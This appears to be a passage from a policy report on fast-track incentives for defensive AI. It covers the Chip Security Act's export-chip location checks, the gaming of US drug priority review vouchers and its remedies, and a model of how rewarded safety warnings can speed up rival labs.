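Nuclear arms control offers a precedent. From 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency designed instruments that would confirm facts about stored weapons material with a red or green light, without revealing how the weapons worked. The project ended in 2002 and neither country put the instruments into use, mainly for political reasons. A fast track could not have created the political will. But governments could accredit shared inspection equipment before negotiating an AI agreement, so that technical approval would not delay it by months once leaders were ready.

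### Easier licences for chips that can be checked

The nearest proposal to a fast track for verification is in the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require checks on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to none in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Its sponsor offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June (Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). That version would require the commerce secretary to develop incentives for the industry to adopt the checks, and to report on whether chips with them could go to more countries under more flexible export rules.

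GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, which make location technology, told Congress in a letter that better verification would increase sales and speed up export approvals, according to a Sputnik report relaying NBC News. The companies acknowledged that they stand to benefit.

By 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had agreed to add the measure to the defence bill. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), but leaders had not yet released the final text. Two other measures in the package would tighten restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, so export rules are unlikely to loosen overall.

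The table assumes that the June text becomes law unchanged at the end of December 2026.

| Step | Deadline in the June text | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report that may recommend more flexible export rules | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Checks required on exported chips | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Assessment of stronger checks | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Stronger checks required, if the secretary chooses | 2 years after the assessment | December 2030 |

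The original *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would have required location verification within 180 days, a shorter deadline than in the revised bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that AI may advance too far before the new deadlines arrive. This is a fair objection, though the secretary can act sooner.

The June text also lets the secretary accept on-site audits or a trusted company's written assurances instead of a location signal. Rehman points out that the text calls for "periodic" audits without requiring surprise ones, so a dishonest owner could move chips before the auditors arrive. If 1 per cent of a data centre's chips are missing, an auditor who checks 300 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of noticing, but that chance falls to almost nothing if the owner can borrow replacements for the day.

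The timetable weakens the licensing incentive, because once every exported chip must have the checks, they no longer set any exporter apart. Easier licensing could reward companies that adopt the checks before the deadline or install stronger ones than the law requires. Such an incentive would make most sense for tamper-evident hardware, because the June text does not direct the secretary to require physical changes to chips for location verification.

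Easier licences can also undo the benefit of verification. Suppose the United States exports 100,000 chips to a country and smugglers divert 5 per cent, or 5,000. If location checks cut the diverted share to 2 per cent but easier licensing raises exports to 300,000, smugglers end up with 6,000 chips. In this example, verification reduces the number of diverted chips only if exports stay below 2.5 times their old level.

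Nvidia has set up a private version of the same bargain. On 30 November it said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The companies must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. While chips are scarce, a good relationship with Nvidia may matter as much to them as an easier export licence.

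### Surveillance and security

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's own staff had privately told him that chip tracking was feasible (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, says prototypes already run on H100 chips. It complains of a catch-22 in which trade groups oppose deployment until someone has tested the technology at global scale.

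Nvidia's announcement largely settles whether companies can locate chips, but it does not show that the system would withstand a well-funded smuggler. A government should find out whether it would before loosening any export rule in return.

Foreign customers worry that a function for checking a chip could also be used to spy on it or switch it off. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors in one of its chips, but the company denied there were any. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft of the bill as prohibiting features that weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. The June text is looser. It states only that nothing in it directs the secretary to require a kill switch or to seriously undermine a chip's security, which does not forbid the secretary from doing either.

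The chip's reply to a location check need not contain anything about a hospital's patients or the model it is running, and the server could report only whether the chip is in an approved country. The records that build up around the check are a larger risk. The June text lets the secretary keep a register of every exported chip's location and current user. Rehman wants the register to be compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty, but it would also show foreign spies and saboteurs where the world's AI computing power is. A safer design would leave detailed records with separate custodians and let officials see an entry only when a check fails.

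The register would leave a large gap in treaty verification because the June text exempts chips inside the United States, where many leading developers train their models. Other governments would be unlikely to accept inspections that spared American companies.

Fears that the checks will expand also have some basis. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to have a licence to operate, verified before the chip could connect. A hospital could then lose its AI tools because a licence server failed or an official made a mistake. Any such law should give hospitals and other essential users a long grace period before a chip stops working.

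## How a fast track could be gamed

Vouchers, easier licences and quicker approvals are worth money, so some companies will try to get them while providing little protection in return. In the best-documented cases, companies legally obtained drug vouchers for much less work than Congress had intended.

A larger reward also changes who applies. In the earlier screening example, the test admitted 18 suitable products and 12 unsuitable ones. If a larger reward draws 80 more unsuitable applicants and the test still admits 15 per cent of them, unsuitable products rise from 12 of 30 admissions to 24 of 42. The fast track then does more good than harm only if the average harm from an unsuitable product is less than three-quarters of the average benefit from a suitable one. Halving the error rate to 7.5 per cent would bring the number of unsuitable admissions back to 12. Alternatively, if the error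 rate stayed at 15 per cent but the reward also attracted 20 more suitable applicants, the original proportions would return.

### Rewards for work already done

The 2007 law on tropical disease vouchers treated a drug as new if the FDA had never approved its active ingredient. A medicine that doctors abroad had prescribed for decades could therefore earn a voucher. Goh, Outterson and Kesselheim (2026) reviewed all 14 tropical disease vouchers awarded up to 2024 in *Priority without progress*. About half went to products that at least one country affected by the disease had already approved or used. The two drugs with the longest histories treat Chagas disease, a parasitic infection common in Latin America, where patients had been taking benznidazole for nearly 48 years and nifurtimox for more than 50 before the FDA approved them.

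The most notorious voucher was awarded for miltefosine, a treatment for the parasitic disease leishmaniasis that India had approved in 2002. According to Shahriar and Alpern (2020), in *Antiparasitic Drugs in the United States*, Paladin Labs bought the rights for $8.5 million in 2008 and spent roughly $10 million seeking US approval. When a larger company took over Paladin, Paladin's chief executive moved the drug into a new business, Knight Therapeutics. The FDA approved miltefosine in March 2014, and in November Knight sold the voucher for $125 million, nearly seven times the combined cost of buying the rights and seeking approval. The drug did not go on sale in the United States until April 2016.

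In *The Tropical Disease Priority Review Voucher*, Berman and Radhakrishna (2017) defended the programme, which they said offered "spectacular financial compensation" for winning approval. Radhakrishna worked for Knight. The approval gave American patients their first approved oral drug for the disease, but $125 million was a high price for a filing based largely on other people's research.

Benznidazole nearly became a similar case. The FDA made Chagas disease eligible for vouchers in August 2015. That November Martin Shkreli, already notorious for raising the price of another antiparasitic drug, took over KaloBios, which then agreed to buy rights to benznidazole. *Access to benznidazole for Chagas disease in the United States* (Alpern, Lopez-Velez and Stauffer, 2017) reported that KaloBios planned to rely on existing evidence that the drug was safe and effective. A rival partnership that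 included the nonprofit Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative won the approval and the voucher instead. According to Gosnell and colleagues, two of the partners had agreed to spend half their profits from the voucher on charitable work, including access to the drug.

The rules would have rewarded either applicant equally. Critics disagree about whether the partnership deserved its voucher. Olliaro and Torreele (2024), in *The priority review voucher*, say that four of the 14 tropical disease vouchers involved no innovation, but they don't include benznidazole because they consider the version for children a welcome improvement. Goh and colleagues are less impressed. After the approval, the number of people in the United States who obtained the drug rose from under five a month to 13 a month, while about 300,000 people there are infected.

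Some rewards for old work are unavoidable. Brennan reported in 2016 that the first six paediatric vouchers had all gone to drugs already in development when the voucher programme began. Drugs take so long to develop that work on almost any early winner would have started before the programme did. These companies received a windfall without necessarily gaming the system.

### The novelty rule

Ridley (2017), in *Priorities for the Priority Review Voucher*, suggested requiring companies with a drug already available abroad to certify that they had done new clinical research since the 2007 law. Congress passed a similar rule later in 2017. According to FDA's *Tropical Disease Priority Review Voucher Program*, applications submitted after 30 September 2017 must include at least one new clinical study that the applicant ran or sponsored and that is essential to the approval. The applicant must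 also attest that nobody had used the study to seek approval in India, Brazil, Thailand or certain other countries before 27 September 2007.

This rule would have blocked the miltefosine voucher, because Paladin's application relied on trials the company had not conducted. But it did not stop Novartis from winning a voucher in February 2019 for triclabendazole, a treatment for liver flukes that Egypt had registered in 1998. *Tropical Disease PRV Fix Didn't Stop Novartis From Winning Another* (Brennan, 2019) found that the first portion of the application was dated 21 September 2017, nine days before the cut-off. The application itself was dated June 2018, but the FDA applied the old rules.

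The timing does not prove that Novartis meant to avoid the new test. The company submitted data from more than 20 studies and was donating the drug through the World Health Organization. Still, the case shows how rolling review can help applicants escape a rule change. A regulator could prevent this by applying the rules in force when the last part of the file arrives, but the rules might then change while an honest applicant is still submitting.

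The rule also requires a new study, but the drug can be old. In 2020, three years after the rule took effect, Bayer won a voucher for nifurtimox, an existing drug, when the FDA approved it for children.

Ridley told Gosnell and colleagues that the "low-hanging fruit has now been plucked", because companies have already claimed vouchers for most of the suitable old drugs. That is plausible for tropical medicine, where few new drugs appear. AI companies release products constantly, so every year they would have more existing products to submit for a defensive AI prize.

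Goh and colleagues would prefer Congress to repeal the programme, but if it survives, they suggest excluding products with long histories of use abroad. Such a test could easily be too strict. Vets had used moxidectin since the 1990s, so a rule based on the age of the ingredient would have excluded it as a river blindness drug, despite years of new work on treating people. An AI agency could instead reward only a product's improvement over the version on sale when the agency announced the prize.

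A novelty test makes sense for prizes and vouchers but not for faster review. If a ten-year-old tool is still waiting for approval, approving it sooner protects a hospital just as well as approving a new one.

### Fitting the product to the criteria

Relabelling may be the simplest tactic for an AI company. For example, a developer could add a hospital dashboard to its general-purpose coding model and submit the package as a hospital defence system. Everything in the application could be true, but if the approval covered the whole model, the developer could release it early to everybody. The draft eligibility rule would prevent this by limiting eligibility to a particular defensive use, provided officials check a year later who the customers are. If hospitals account for 3 per cent of the product's use, the label was probably a pretext.

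Another tactic is to split a product, or the problem it addresses, until each piece qualifies. Critics have long accused drug companies of doing this under the US orphan drug law, which rewards treatments for diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. A disease with 450,000 patients is too common to qualify, but three subtypes with 150,000 patients each would be rare enough. The accusation is hard to judge in any particular case because some common diseases are actually several different ones. To prevent this tactic, the FDA accepts part of a common disease only if something about the drug makes it unsuitable for the other patients.

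Companies that win approval for an orphan drug get up to seven years of protection from competitors. In February 2026 Congress limited that protection to the approved use, instead of the entire rare disease, according to JD Supra's *Congress Reauthorizes the Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program*. Each approval is now worth less, but a company that wants to protect its drug across a whole disease may have more reason to seek approval for one use after another.

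Eligibility rules sometimes force applicants to split one application into two. Under the U.S. Code, a company can earn a rare paediatric disease voucher only if its original application does not seek approval for adults. If the drug works at any age, the company has to seek adult approval in a later application to earn the voucher, so adults may wait longer for the drug. The law does limit the reward to one voucher per drug, even if the drug qualifies under more than one programme.

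An AI developer might submit the scanning part of the flaw-finding tool and sell the exploit-writing part separately. The scanner would pass, and customers who bought both would have the tool that officials had refused. Officials should judge products together if the developer designed them to work together, and give only one reward for each underlying system.

### Changing course after approval

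Knight could sell its voucher long before it sold any miltefosine. The paediatric law is meant to prevent this by letting the FDA revoke a voucher if the company does not market the drug in the United States within 365 days of approval. The company must also report within five years how many people have the disease and how much of the drug it has distributed.

A similar power would have come too late for miltefosine. Knight sold its voucher about eight months after the approval, so revoking it at the end of the year would have punished the buyer, Gilead. A voucher also can't be revoked once a buyer has used it. Shahriar and Alpern suggest withholding the voucher until the drug is available at a fair price. That would be more effective, but it would make small developers wait longer for money they may need to launch the drug.

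An AI developer could change the product as well as the sales plan. Suppose it wins approval for an online tool that makes customers prove they control a system before scanning it. A few months later, it relaxes the check because too many customers are giving up. Nothing in the original application was false. Unannounced audits would catch this, but they would also take up staff time at developers that had kept their promises.

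Other applicants may not be defenders. A front company could claim to look after the networks of several hospitals. Officials could ask the hospitals to confirm this before granting access, but an honest new consultancy with no clients would fail the same check.

### Lobbying

Companies have the most to gain from lobbying when officials have discretion. The FDA's decision to make Chagas disease eligible for vouchers was potentially worth hundreds of millions of dollars to whoever first got a suitable drug approved.

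The FDA handles this discretion fairly well. Anyone can propose a disease through a public docket, and the agency publishes its decisions, including refusals. It has added nine diseases in this way and turned down three. Even so, one drug company told GAO that the process was not transparent and that it wanted a clearer timetable. Publishing decisions can also hurt applicants, because a proposal may reveal to competitors which disease a company is working on.

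The FDA Commissioner's voucher and the White House's framework for reviewing AI models gave outsiders much less to check. In September more than 25 organisations asked the White House to publish the framework, which it had shown only to selected companies. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reported that those companies were mostly large. A company that has read the rules can design its application to fit them and lobby for changes that its smaller rivals do not know are under discussion.

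### Making cheating unprofitable

Many of these tactics are legal, and only better rules can stop them. When a company makes a false claim, penalties can help too. Cheating fails to pay when

chance of detection × penalty > chance of escape × gain.

If a false claim would bring in $100 million and officials detect one in five, the penalty must exceed $400 million to make such claims unprofitable on average, because 0.2 × 400 equals 0.8 × 100. This assumes that a company loses the $100 million if caught. If it has already sold a voucher and keeps the money, the penalty must exceed $500 million.

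| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter a $100 million fraud |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than $1.9 billion |
| 20% | More than $400 million |
| 50% | More than $100 million |
| 80% | More than $25 million |

Better detection is much more practical than enormous fines. A small company could not pay $400 million, so a fine that large would deter it little more than one just big enough to bankrupt it. Large fines also frighten honest applicants. If auditors wrongly find against 2 per cent of them, a $400 million fine costs them an average of $8 million each.

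A bond deals with companies that could not pay a penalty later, because the applicant deposits money at the start and loses it if officials prove that it lied. If audits catch 80 per cent of false claims, a bond of a little over $25 million is enough to deter a $100 million fraud. But if an honest company's cost of capital is 10 per cent a year, tying up $25 million for two years costs it about $5 million. The nonprofit behind moxidectin raised only $13 million from its outside investor and would have struggled to provide such a bond.

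The government could instead withhold the prize until after the audit. A small developer would then need no deposit, but it would have to finance its work for longer. The government would still need some penalty, because a developer that risked losing only the cost of applying might think cheating was worth it.

Fines and forfeited bonds should require proof of deception, even though an honest mistake can be enough to end a product's eligibility.

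None of this would deter a hostile intelligence service posing as a hospital contractor, because it isn't seeking profit and would gladly forfeit a bond to get a powerful cyber model. Only checks before access and the ability to cut users off quickly offer much protection against such an applicant.

### What the remedies cost

| Tactic | Remedy | Cost to honest applicants | Record of use |
|---|---|---|---|
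| Relabelling a general product | Approve one named use and audit the customers | A separate application for each use, and more record-keeping | EPA judges reduced-risk pesticides one use at a time |
| Claiming a reward for old work | Novelty test | May exclude useful improvements to old products | Tropical disease vouchers since 2017 |
| Splitting a product | One reward per product or underlying system | No extra reward for a genuine second use | Paediatric vouchers |
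| Changing course after approval | Audits and revocation, backed by a bond | Staff time and tied-up money | The FDA can revoke paediatric vouchers, but the law requires no bond |
| Posing as a defender | Confirmation from the organisations it protects | Excludes some new or very small firms | AI companies' access schemes vet users in various ways |
| Flooding the agency with weak applications | Cap on places | Good applicants may arrive after the places have gone | US green patents, capped at 3,500 applications |
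| Lobbying officials | Published decisions and an expiry date | Competitors learn more, and future rules are uncertain | The FDA must announce each paediatric voucher within 30 days, and that programme expires in 2029 |

An expiry date, often called a sunset, makes Congress reconsider a programme that may no longer work. It also gives the companies that benefit a regular reason to lobby. Congress extended the rare paediatric disease voucher programme three times in late 2020, once by only a week. When the programme lapsed in December 2024, developers spent over a year in what Pharmaceutical Technology's *Rare paediatric disease voucher programme makes long awaited US return* called "regulatory limbo".

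An earlier version of the law offered some protection against this. A drug that the FDA had designated before the deadline could still earn a voucher if it was approved within the next two years. An AI fast track could likewise let applicants finish their reviews after the expiry date. A few months should be enough for most AI tools, and a longer grace period would largely defeat the purpose of the expiry date.

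### When honest warnings help a rival

Rewards can also do harm when everyone is honest. The government might, for example, offer faster review to AI companies that warn defenders about dangerous capabilities. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish a verified warning. If it does, defenders protect themselves, which reduces the risk of an accident that would hurt the whole industry. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival that reads the warning may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up its own research.

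Advanced laboratories have more to lose if a warning leads a rival to speed up, so they stay silent more often than others. The rival takes this into account and treats a voluntary warning as weaker evidence of progress. If it sped up after every warning, so many advanced laboratories would stop publishing warnings that speeding up would no longer be worthwhile. When rewards are small or moderate, the rival therefore speeds up only some of the time.

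A larger reward persuades more laboratories to speak. If the rival did not react, more of the warnings would come from advanced laboratories. It does react, by speeding up more often, and this discourages just enough of those laboratories to keep the mix the same. Ding gives a worked example, in which the units of reward are arbitrary:

| Outside reward for a warning | Projects that produce a public warning | Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | Change in accident risk, in percentage points |
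|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 2.6% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 4.2% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 7.7% | 100% | +0.077 |

In this example, a modest reward nearly doubles the safety benefit, while a large one makes the warnings harmful on balance. An auditor who read the warnings would find nothing wrong, because all of them are true. Even the share from advanced laboratories stays at 60 per cent in the first three rows. The auditor would have to look at what the rival was doing to find the problem.

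The model supports a cap on rewards, but its figures are invented, so a government can't use them to decide where to set the cap. The best reward may be zero if a laboratory would suffer enough from an accident that it already has sufficient reason to warn people. In that case, a larger reward only encourages the rival.

In Ding's model, voluntary warnings always reduce risk when there is no outside reward for giving them, because a laboratory that gains only from preventing an accident will warn only when the extra protection outweighs the danger from a faster rival. Real companies may also gain publicity from warnings, which weakens this guarantee. OpenAI's chief executive described Anthropic's presentation of Mythos as "fear-based marketing". Ding notes that no one can tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

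Ding also considers letting laboratories report confidentially to defenders for the same outside reward. With a reward of 3.25, the chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning falls from 61 to 8 per cent, because advanced laboratories can avoid attention by reporting confidentially. The reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large, even though a confidential report protects only two-thirds as much as a public one.

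This result depends on the rival never learning of the confidential reports. A developer could probably warn a few software makers in secret, but a warning that thousands of hospitals had to act on would soon reach its competitors.
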